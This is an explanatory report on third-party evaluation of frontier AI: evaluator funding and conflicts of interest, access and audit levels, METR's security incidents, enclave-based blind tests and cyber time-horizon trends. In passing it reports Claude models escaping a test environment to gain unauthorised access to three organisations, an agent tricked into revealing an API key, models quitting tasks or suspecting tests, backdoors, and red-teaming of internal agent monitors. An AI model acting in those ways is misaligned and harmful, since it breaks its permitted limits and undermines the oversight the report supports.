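Redwood did become smaller. Four of the researchers listed in its 2023 filing left that year, before revenue fell. But the drop in spending makes the change look larger than it was, because 2023 spending included about $5.1 million in grants to others, according to GrantExec's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. Without those grants, spending fell from about $7.5 million to $2.9 million.

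The filings do not show why Redwood received no large new grant in 2024. A funder may have turned it down, or it may not have needed to ask. Coefficient Giving's later grant of $36 million suggests that the foundation had not lost confidence in Redwood. If Redwood records most of that grant in a single year, its revenue for that year will make it look financially healthier than it is. Reserves, yearly spending and the end dates of grants are better measures of such a group's health than revenue.

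### METR's rules on money

METR's published rules are fairly strict. It has not accepted money from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier companies, and its *Why donate?* extends this to gifts made at their direction. It does use large quantities of free tokens from the companies, the units of text by which they normally charge for using their models. It tries to reduce conflicts of interest and promises to disclose any remaining ones in the report of each company assessment.

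The rule on donations from employees has become stricter. In the earlier appeal, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now bans employee donations, which closes off what may become the largest source of money for AI safety. It is less clear how the ban applies when an employee pays into a pooled fund without naming a recipient and the fund later supports METR.

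Safety research groups can have social as well as financial ties to AI companies. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Barnes sold all her OpenAI equity to reduce any real or perceived conflict of interest.

Conflicts of interest from employment are harder to deal with. METR published an assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 while one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. Bak-Coleman found that METR had answered "No" to the employment question on the AEF-1 checklist, because the question covers only people who work for a developer at the time of the evaluation. By comparison, the journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. METR did not hide the job talks, since Bak-Coleman's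 evidence for them is METR's own disclosure page. But the checklist question was too narrow, and a reader who relied on the checklist alone would have missed an obvious conflict.

The ban on company cash does not fully remove financial dependence either. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that tokens are the main product AI companies sell, and that METR's free tokens would be worth many millions of dollars if it resold them. Gyges does not suggest that METR would do this, but the tokens save METR money that it would otherwise have to raise.

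A company that supplies tokens for a particular evaluation is giving the evaluator access to the model being tested, much as a factory owner lets in an inspector. Tokens for research and engineering are closer to a donation. Barnes wrote that several companies also gave METR continuing free access for research unconnected with any evaluation, and she listed both arrangements among METR's conflicting incentives.

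METR could reduce its dependence on free tokens by paying for the ones it uses in general research. It could probably afford to, given its recent fundraising, and foundations sometimes pay for computing. Coefficient Giving, for example, gave Epoch a separate computing budget of $600,000 in July 2026. A smaller step would be to publish the market value of the tokens each company gives, so that outsiders could compare it with METR's budget. Under either change, METR would still depend on companies for access to unreleased models and internal records, which are not for sale. That dependence is therefore probably more serious than the dependence on free tokens.

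### Who funds the tests in system cards

The examples above come mostly from groups that publish a lot about themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, is broader. It matches all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that carried them out and to those organisations' funders.

The study found that 68% of the evaluations were internal. About 166 came from outside organisations, or just over two per system card. The same few outside organisations appeared in several developers' cards, and some had received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. Much of the funding came from a small number of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it was significantly more concentrated than expected if money had been allocated by chance.

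The 68% figure counts each evaluation once, whether it was a brief check or a month of testing, so it doesn't measure effort. The comparison with chance makes it unlikely that the pattern is an accident, but a few funders would dominate any small field in which few people were willing to pay. The comparison also can't show that concentrated funding changed any result.

The paper also acknowledges that its map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. Developers decide which tests to mention in a system card, and the funding records are just as patchy. METR names its donors without amounts, Redwood's tax data name no donors, and Epoch may leave out contracts worth less than $30,000. The missing records could include more industry money or small independent donors, so it is hard to say in which direction the map is wrong.

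### The funders' ties to Anthropic

In 2026 critics argued that the money for independent evaluation can be traced back to Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, the last piece in an opening series by the newsletter Inside the Black Box, seems to have been the first to make this case with figures. It drew on a March essay about how wealth from AI companies funds the groups that evaluate them. Gyges made a similar argument about METR in September.

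Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. Redwood's tax filings also list him as an officer or director of Redwood from 2021 until November 2023, which the essay doesn't mention. For part of that time, Redwood was receiving large grants from Open Philanthropy. Gyges also says that Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic.

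The essay's figures are less reliable. It first says that Coefficient Giving has directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, but later gives the same figure as the total for all causes since 2011. Longterm Wiki gives $336 million for AI safety research and governance since 2014 and says this is 12% of the foundation's grants, which implies about $2.8 billion overall. The essay's total for all causes is also implausible because Coefficient Giving's largest grant alone, made with the charity evaluator GiveWell to provide bed nets against malaria, was $276 million.

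The essay then calls the Anthropic co-founders' pledge, which it values at up to $37.8 billion, "roughly seven times" the $336 million, but $37.8 billion is more than a hundred times as much. These mistakes do not undermine the essay's account of who is connected to whom, but its comparisons of scale are too unreliable to repeat. Its estimate that the foundation supplies 30 to 40 percent of tracked AI safety funding may also be unreliable, since it rests on the same $336 million.

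The main reply is that nobody has shown that these conflicts have affected grants or findings. The essay found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient Giving's decisions. It also says that SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices and whose main funder is Tallinn, has marked Anthropic down three times. Coefficient Giving has publicly called for more funders to enter the field. The essay's claim that AI safety has no safeguards against such conflicts is too strong, given METR's policy and AEF-1, though both are voluntary.

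METR can also answer that it sought money elsewhere, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* presents it as the group that chose differently. Gyges disagrees, because METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges thinks Coefficient Giving probably gave RAND the money on the understanding that it would reach METR, but admits having no proof. Even if that is right, $10 million would be a modest part of what METR has raised since 2024. METR depends on Coefficient Giving much less than Epoch or FAR.AI does.

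The reply does not remove the conflict. Conflict-of-interest rules exist because outsiders usually cannot tell whether a funder influenced a decision, so a lack of proven influence is only mildly reassuring. Funders could reply more convincingly by publishing their holdings in AI companies and keeping staff with close ties to a developer out of the relevant grant decisions. Gyges proposed that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the result, which would be fairly cheap for an organisation of its size.

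### A common fund paid for by developers

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels of roughly $19 billion to $100 billion per company, each of the top companies would contribute about $10 million to $50 million, and contributions would rise with the industry's spending.

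An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum standards for assessors, including a record of red-teaming and good security, and approve their methods. After a set period with one company, assessors would have to move to another, as auditors of listed British companies do. They would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, which might benefit from such a fund.

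The fund would deal well with the Arthur Andersen problem because a developer could no longer reward a lenient assessor with another contract or dismiss a strict one. Rotation would limit how close assessors and developers could become. The fund would also give small groups an alternative to relying on a single foundation.

A fund that companies pay into would not make the assessors independent of the industry. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum should convene the founding members and provide the first money. If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes a report can leave, and the fund's managers may choose gentler assessors if they fear losing a large contributor. It is also unclear who could penalize a company that is free to leave. Competitors may welcome harsh tests of each other, but they all have an interest in tests that are cheap and easy to pass, and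 the industry would have a say in the standards.

Another difficulty is that a developer could pay its share into the fund and still spend far more on an assessor it chose itself, and that assessor might then get more attention and better access. Anthropic's commitment to the Accenture arrangement averages at least $200 million a year, four times the most that one company would have paid under the proposal.

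A legal duty to contribute would keep companies from leaving the fund. Illinois has taken a step in this direction with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains. This guarantees demand for auditors, but the developer is still the auditor's client. A stronger version would keep the yearly audit and have the fund appoint the auditor. Even then, the auditor could learn little without the company's cooperation, and some of the auditor's staff might be hoping for a job at the company.

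## Getting access to models and company information

Even a group with enough staff and money can report only on what a developer lets it see. Access ranges from testing a public chatbot as any customer could to reading a company's internal records and questioning its employees. Deeper access generally supports stronger claims, but no single kind is enough to answer every question, so an evaluator should decide what it wants to claim before requesting access.

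### What each kind of access can establish

Anyone can test a released model through its public interface, and others can usually repeat any dangerous result. But with this kind of access, a low score is especially weak evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safety filters may hide what the model can do, and that limits on requests may leave too few runs for a statistically sound result. Testing that begins at release also comes too late to affect the decision to release the model.

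Outside evaluators can study open-weight models much more thoroughly than closed ones. They can run an open-weight model privately as often as they like, train away its refusals and examine its internals. Because a determined criminal can do the same, evaluators can estimate what that criminal could get out of the model. But they learn little about closed models, or about how the developer trained the open one. And if they find a dangerous capability, the developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

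An evaluator with early access tests a closed model through a private interface and can warn the developer of problems before release. It can then report what that version did or did not do in its tests. The findings may not hold for the public version, because developers often keep changing a model until release. Tests that find no problems also can't rule out a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves, because nobody can try every possible prompt.

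A version without safeguards helps evaluators distinguish what a model can't do from what it refuses to do. Developers can provide a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse requests, and can switch off the classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. Evaluators can then estimate what the model could do if its safeguards failed. To judge whether the safeguards work, they need the version that customers will use.

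Customers may see only a summary of a model's chain of thought, but the raw text shows more about why the model succeeded or failed. It can reveal that the model gave up on a task it could have done, or that it suspected it was being tested. An evaluator can use the raw text to support claims about the model's reasoning in the runs the evaluator has read. This evidence alone can't establish that the model had no other motive, because the text may leave out part of what led to the answer.

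Charnock and colleagues place "grey-box" access between querying a model and having full access to its internals. Evaluators with grey-box access can fine-tune the model on their own data and see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next piece of text. If a model would give a certain dangerous answer once in ten thousand tries, testers who see only its answers might need tens of thousands of runs to notice, while testers with log-probabilities can calculate the likelihood of that answer directly. Fine-tuning helps bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss, which gives a better estimate of the worst case.

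White-box access also lets testers see the model's activations and train it towards any objective. This is the best basis for claiming that a model is not hiding an ability, because testers can look for signs of it inside the model as well as in its answers. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that external evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on closed models. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, summer 2026) says that many evaluators do receive weights for certain high-stakes tests, but that these tend to be people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees. The two accounts are compatible if such people do not count as external. Goodfire's researchers, who will work inside OpenAI, will be in a similar position.

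To check whether a company follows its own safety rules, evaluators also need internal documents and staff who will answer questions. In 2026 METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack the systems that monitor the company's internal agents. It later sent another person, with a colleague from Redwood, to do the same at OpenAI. The evaluators could then make claims about safeguards that customers don't see.

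Even evaluators working inside a company see only what their agreement covers. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a digest of research and policy news, reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face hack, but the agreed scope excluded how the agents' behaviour arose in training. Apollo has proposed separate assessments of training runs to examine such questions. An evaluator would test intermediate versions of a model, examine its training data, and review how the developer responded to warning signs. Without such access, outsiders may have to rely on the company's word. OpenAI once told METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings, but METR had no way to check this claim.

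### What the EU Code asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code doesn't define "appropriate" precisely, and Charnock and colleagues wrote their taxonomy partly to fill that gap. They consider separately how deeply evaluators can examine the model, what information evaluators receive and how long they have. They then combine these into three access levels and match each to a standard named in the Code.

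| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, including unfiltered versions and raw chain of thought | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning and log-probabilities | Adds detailed methods of the company's own tests | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
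| AL3 | Adds activations and custom training | Adds full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the outside result.

AL1 requires more than many evaluators have received, even though it sounds basic. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The 20 days come from the Code, under which that is an appropriate length for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues had found no developer that gave outsiders longer.

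Other parts of Charnock and colleagues' reading of the Code are less certain. The Code asks developers to give outsiders the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, along with its chain of thought, for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should have the same access before release, since the security risks are similar. This is reasonable, but a developer could dispute it, and the paper acknowledges that the Code is open to interpretation. Its description of AL1 is also inconsistent, because it says AL1 leaves too little time to repeat tests or design new ones, yet gives it the same minimum as AL2.

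The labels can also cause confusion. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports the work of a task force at RUSI, a British defence think tank. It borrows the three access levels but puts raw chain of thought and system prompts in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put both in AL1. An evaluator negotiating with a developer should therefore list exactly what it needs rather than ask for a level by name.

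### How confident an auditor can be

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. These differ from the access levels, which describe what a developer lets an evaluator see. An evaluator could have white-box access to one model for a week and still know very little about the company, which may be running a riskier model elsewhere.

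| Level | Duration and rough cost | What it adds | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Outside tests of one system and a few staff interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Repeats of the company's own tests, records of decisions, and a check that the tested model is the one in use | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
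| AAL-3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | Continuous monitoring and the right to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new ways to evade detection |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on what the company says. At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that it found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, it might confirm that the company followed its own rules when it released the model. The auditor seriously tries to detect whether the company is lying only at the top two levels.

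Brundage and colleagues are particularly concerned about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor judges the whole company by one part of it. For example, an audit of a public chatbot may be accurate but misleading if employees use a version with fewer safeguards. A company may also secure its public product well but leave its training systems exposed, so a thief could steal the weights and use them without safeguards. Even a sound conclusion can go out of date within days if the company gives the model a new tool or loosens a filter.

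They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be feasible by mid-year, and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 if investment began soon. Their cost estimates, though very uncertain, suggest that small groups could not fund much of this work themselves. By these estimates, Redwood's entire 2024 spending would have paid for at most two AAL-2 audits.

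### What developers stand to lose

Most of the developers' concerns are about security. Hurel and colleagues list seven risks of giving outsiders access. An adversary might steal the model, learn enough about its training to rebuild it, tamper with it, or find ways around its safeguards. Someone with access might also expose information by accident, have a password stolen, or keep an account that should have expired. They rate permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, and querying the model and seeing test results as the least dangerous. Even queries carry some risk, because a competitor can use large numbers of answers to train an imitation.

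Their clearest example involving outside researchers is from February 2023, when Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Most of their other examples involve criminals, employees, contractors or competitors. They acknowledge that their examples are not necessarily specific to outside evaluation and that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google, which has an interest in the subject, supported the project. The evidence that evaluators leak secrets is therefore fairly weak, but a developer could reasonably worry about even a small chance that a model that was very expensive to train would leak.

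Access also takes up staff time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes how member companies approach outside testing, notes that repeating a developer's tests can take substantial time and computing power, and that few organisations can do such work rigorously and securely. It recommends that developers share only the minimum information necessary, and that evaluators show they can protect secrets before they receive any. These rules make sense for security, but if the developer alone decides what is necessary, it can withhold a document that would have raised a new question.

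Brundage and colleagues also briefly mention that sharing sensitive information can create legal risks for a company. For example, someone suing the company could presumably use an evaluator's written warning as evidence that it knew of a danger.

Hurel and colleagues deliberately considered only human attackers and human mistakes, but the events of 2026 added a risk from the models themselves. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from within, or while interacting with, a third-party test environment. The models then gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Evaluators now have to contain the model as well as keep attackers out.

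Developers can reduce most of these risks without refusing access. They can let evaluators run grey-box and some white-box tests through an interface, which keeps the weights on the company's servers. They can also bring evaluators on site, give them monitored laptops and temporary accounts, and show the most sensitive material to only a few of them under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies considering a merger use similar "clean teams" to examine each other's secrets. Charnock and colleagues think such measures make AL2 clearly feasible for developers. But the measures do less to answer the objection about staff time, because they also take staff time.

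### How METR protects secrets, and two near-misses

METR has described how it protects the confidential information it holds from several competing companies. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels and labels documents and chat channels accordingly, so staff do not have to rely on memory. When a developer provides an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, and call the developer the "playful-panda lab". Only researchers evaluating the model can run it or read its answers, and they use a private copy of METR's code.

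Much of the policy covers ordinary conversation. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them not to bet on prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of. It also warns against confirming that it does not have access to something, since a few denials could reveal what it does have. Staff may discuss specific public findings, but should avoid sweeping remarks about what the companies' models can do. These rules protect the developers but leave the public less informed, because the people who know most about unreleased models can say very little about them.

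METR (2026) later reported two security incidents. In March, about a month after it described these precautions, attackers stole an API key, a code that lets a program use a developer's models. A researcher had been running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app that AI had largely written. A flaw in the app silently switched off the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and got an agent to reveal the key by asking for it. Over three weeks, the attackers used about $600,000 in credits for public models. The developer had given METR these credits for free, so the key had no spending limit and METR received no bill that would have alerted it to the theft.

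In May, hackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally left a database of unpublished test results open to queries. The database was supposed to contain only results from non-sensitive models, but METR had mistakenly included some output from sensitive ones. An outside security researcher reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had briefly tried the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had noticed the flaw.

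METR investigated both incidents with its security consultants and concluded that the attackers had obtained no sensitive information. Its internal barriers worked in March, because the researcher with the exposed server had no access to sensitive models. They were less useful in May, because someone had put data outside them that should have been inside. METR has since hired a security lead, added spending alerts where possible and separated its public services from its internal systems. METR is among the best-funded independent groups, so smaller ones should probably expect to do worse and hold as little sensitive data as they can.

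### Testing without an agreement

Groups without an agreement avoid most of these duties, but they must accept the developer's ordinary terms of service. These terms commonly forbid trying to bypass a model's safeguards, which red-teamers need to do. The company can close the account of anyone it catches, and a group that depends on that account may have to abandon its study. Hurel and colleagues report that access policies vary greatly between companies, and that strict rules have limited where and how independent researchers can run meaningful tests.

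Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to create safe harbours, which would protect researchers who act in good faith and follow established practices. Hurel and colleagues also recommend safe-harbour provisions, but as terms in a contract between developer and evaluator, so they would not protect a group without a contract.

Models that are good at hacking are especially hard for outside groups to test. Their filters may block legitimate security questions, and developers can reserve the most capable versions for approved users. METR says that some models now have know-your-customer checks, which require users to prove who they are, and that governments restrict access to other models. A group that can't get approval has to test a weaker model, and can't safely infer from the results what the restricted one can do.

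Outside evaluators also have little time. They can start only when a model is released, and its successor may arrive before they publish. If the developer then withdraws the older model, nobody can check their results. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need continued access to superseded models.

Evaluators who test a closed model through its developer's interface also send the developer their questions. If those questions end up in training data, later models may do well on the test because they were trained on it. Developers can promise not to keep the questions, but evaluators have to trust them.

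### The AVERI pilot

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that traditionally either the evaluator gives the developer its questions or the developer gives the evaluator its model's weights. In practice, evaluators have nearly always handed over their questions. Trask and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

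In summer 2026, Google DeepMind tried an alternative with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American nonprofit led by Brundage that promotes outside auditing. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons. The questions covered dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions.

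Both tests took place in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment whose chips encrypt everything in memory with keys that even the computer's owner cannot read. The hardware also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches software it trusts before sending in its secret material, which was the model's weights for Google and the questions for AVERI. Once both sides approve the test, the enclave runs it and sends the results to the side or sides they agreed on.

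Each side may also want to hide some of its code, and hidden code could be written to leak the other side's secrets. Trask and colleagues prevent this by limiting what the hidden code can do. A program that runs an AI model is mostly simple operations, such as adding tables of numbers, which are not secret and cannot send data anywhere. If the enclave's software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, the other side can accept them without reading them.

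The pilot fell short of this design. Rebuilding Google's software from open components would have taken too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code but agreed to go ahead anyway. The enclave was in Google's own cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the report containing the fingerprint. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google, although less than if it had sent the questions through the ordinary interface.

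It is also unclear how well the method would work on the largest models. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK institute, had used the very old model GPT-2 and five rows of test data, so the AVERI pilot was a real advance. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fits on a single chip, while the biggest models would need many connected machines. Trask and colleagues call it "frontier-class", but it had been generally available for more than a year, so it would probably fail the one-year test in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Legal agreements and code review were bigger obstacles than computing time, since Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from encryption at under 5%.

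The enclave let AVERI see only the model's answers. Charnock and colleagues hope that similar tools will eventually allow white-box tests without exposing the weights. AVERI took no payment for the pilot. It graded the answers itself and gave Google a confidential report, but neither published a safety score, so the public still does not know how the model did.

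## Measuring what models can do in cyberattacks

Hacking is one of the few dangerous capabilities for which several outside groups have published comparable numbers. Their tests range from small puzzles to flaws in real software, and a high score means something different on each.

### Puzzles, simulated networks and real software

The most common test is the capture-the-flag puzzle, a format that comes from hacking competitions. The model has to exploit a planted weakness to reach a hidden string of characters, the flag. A typical puzzle tests one skill, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. A model that solves hard puzzles has some of the skills of a professional attacker. But each puzzle is guaranteed to contain a weakness, and nobody is defending the system.

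Models have solved most of the well-known public puzzles. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, top scores on Cybench, a common benchmark, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Most of the rise came in the second half of 2025.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* looks instead at what people can do with the models' help. In RAND's tests with human participants, the harder puzzles were very difficult even for technical users who had eight hours and a chatbot from August 2025. RAND now says that people with no cyber expertise can solve all of them using AI agents. This is more direct evidence about misuse than a model's own score, although RAND notes that testing only attacks leaves out how AI helps defenders.

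A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to complete a whole chain of steps, so it also tests planning and recovery from mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has two ranges. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and "Cooling Tower" has seven steps. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a security study that summarises AISI's paper on the ranges, reports that the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 to 9.8 in about 18 months, with the amount of computing held fixed. AISI later tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. But the attacker in these ranges starts with a foothold inside a small network that nobody defends. The results are therefore worrying for small organisations with weak security,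 but they are much weaker evidence of the risk to a bank with a security team on watch.

Other tests use flaws in real software. Benchmarks such as CVEBench and CyberGym use flaws already reported. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, had AI agents write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. The agents produced more than 40 exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six and Claude Opus 4.5 in four. Heelan concluded that an attacker may soon be limited mainly by how many tokens it can process rather than how many hackers it employs. An exploit is only one part of an attack, though, and the attacker still has to get into a network and stay there.

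### How the time horizon works

A percentage score depends on how hard the tasks are, so 82% on one benchmark could be less impressive than 60% on another. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed using the time a skilled person needs for a task as a common scale.

To measure how long tasks take people, METR first paid professionals in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its 170 original tasks. It collected more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and used the geometric mean time of the successful ones as the length of each task. For 21 tasks without such times, it used researchers' estimates. Counting only successes probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, because some of the people who would have needed longest gave up.

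The testers then give the model tools and run it several times on each task, marking every attempt as a success or a failure. METR now makes six attempts per task, for a total of roughly 1,000 runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says this typically takes at least one to two weeks, because software breaks and people have to check suspicious runs.

Finally, the testers fit a curve to the results:

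P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the time a person takes, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the probability of success is one half. Each doubling of t subtracts b from b(log2 h − log2 t). A computer finds the values of h and b that best match the model's record.

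Suppose h is 2 hours and b is 0.6. An 8-hour task is two doublings longer than h, so b(log2 h − log2 t) is 0.6 × (1 − 3) = −1.2. The model's chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(1.2)), or about 23%.

We can also solve the formula for the 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds four times in five. At that length, b(log2 h − log2 t) equals ln(0.8/0.2), which is 1.386. Dividing by b = 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is two hours halved 2.31 times, or about 24 minutes.

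The same model therefore has a horizon of two hours at 50% reliability and 24 minutes at 80%. This fivefold difference is realistic, as Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The 50% figure may be more relevant for an attacker who can try again, and the 80% figure for one whose first failure would alert the defenders.

The time horizon refers to the amount of human labour a model can replace. METR (2026) has had to explain this because people often take it to mean how long a model can work on its own, when models usually finish much faster than people do. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may also have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. For example, GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another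 third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The result also depends on whose work the testers time. When METR tested models on repairs to its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the models' results were consistent with the contractors' times. A horizon is therefore best read as the time a competent newcomer would need to solve a self-contained problem.

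Real jobs are messier than test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated METR-style time horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on AI use inside those companies. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted the estimates from another index of capabilities, so I would not put much weight on the exact ratios. But METR also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and an attack on a real company's network is likely to be messy.

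### How fast the horizon grows

Researchers measure the speed of progress by plotting log2 h for successive leading models against their release dates and fitting a straight line. The slope is the number of doublings of h per month, so one divided by the slope is the doubling time in months.

Lyptus Research, a small Australian nonprofit, has measured time horizons for cyberattacks. The horizon grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. That is about 8.6 doublings in 84 months, or one every 9.8 months, which matches Lyptus's trend line through all the leading models. Lyptus gets a doubling time of 5.7 months when it uses only models released since 2024, so the estimate depends heavily on the starting date.

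METR originally estimated that the horizon for software tasks doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR was more confident in this trend than in the horizon of any one model, because if the tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long but the slope will hardly change.

### What the cyber studies found

In June 2025, Lyptus's founder, Sean Peters, made a rougher estimate by applying METR's method to five cyber benchmarks. He found a 50% horizon of only six minutes for the best models (Peters, 2025). Many of the human times were based on competition records, which give the fastest team's time to solve a puzzle. In an online discussion, Peters (2025) agreed that these times understated how long a typical expert would need, and that this could be a major reason the horizons were so far below METR's.

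The 2026 study corrected much of this. Ten security professionals helped Lyptus calibrate the human times for 291 tasks, according to *Import AI 452*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders (Clark, 2026). The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, which had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, respectively. An increase from 6 minutes to 3.2 hours is five doublings, but the two measurements were only about eight months apart. Neither study's trend would produce more than two doublings in that time, so most of the jump probably comes from better methods.

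AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* provides a government comparison. It reports the 80% horizon, which is the length of task, measured in expert time, that a model is expected to complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the others.

| Study | Human times | Tokens per task | 50% or 80% horizon | Doubling time |
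|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | Mostly estimates, anchored on competition records | One attempt, budget not reported | 50% | About 5 months |
| Lyptus, early 2026 | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | 2 million | 50% | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| AISI, February 2026 | Over a third timed, the rest expert estimates | 2.5 million | 80% | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

AISI's estimate had been 8 months in November 2025. Dropping any single model from the February data leaves the new estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it does not depend on any one result. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend.

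The agreement between AISI and Lyptus is fairly good evidence that the cyber horizon has been doubling about twice a year, or faster, because they used different tasks, human times and reliability levels. But both used METR's method and tested some of the same models, so any flaw in the method would affect both results.

Lyptus also tested an open-weight model, GLM-5, and found it 5.7 months behind the best closed models. If that gap is typical, in about half a year anyone will be able to run a model with today's best cyber skills, without the filters companies put on their own services. The estimate depends heavily on one recent model, though.

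### How computing budgets change the score

These horizons would all have been longer if the testers had let the models use more tokens. When Lyptus raised the limit from 2 million to 10 million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At Lyptus's doubling time, that increase equals about ten months of progress.

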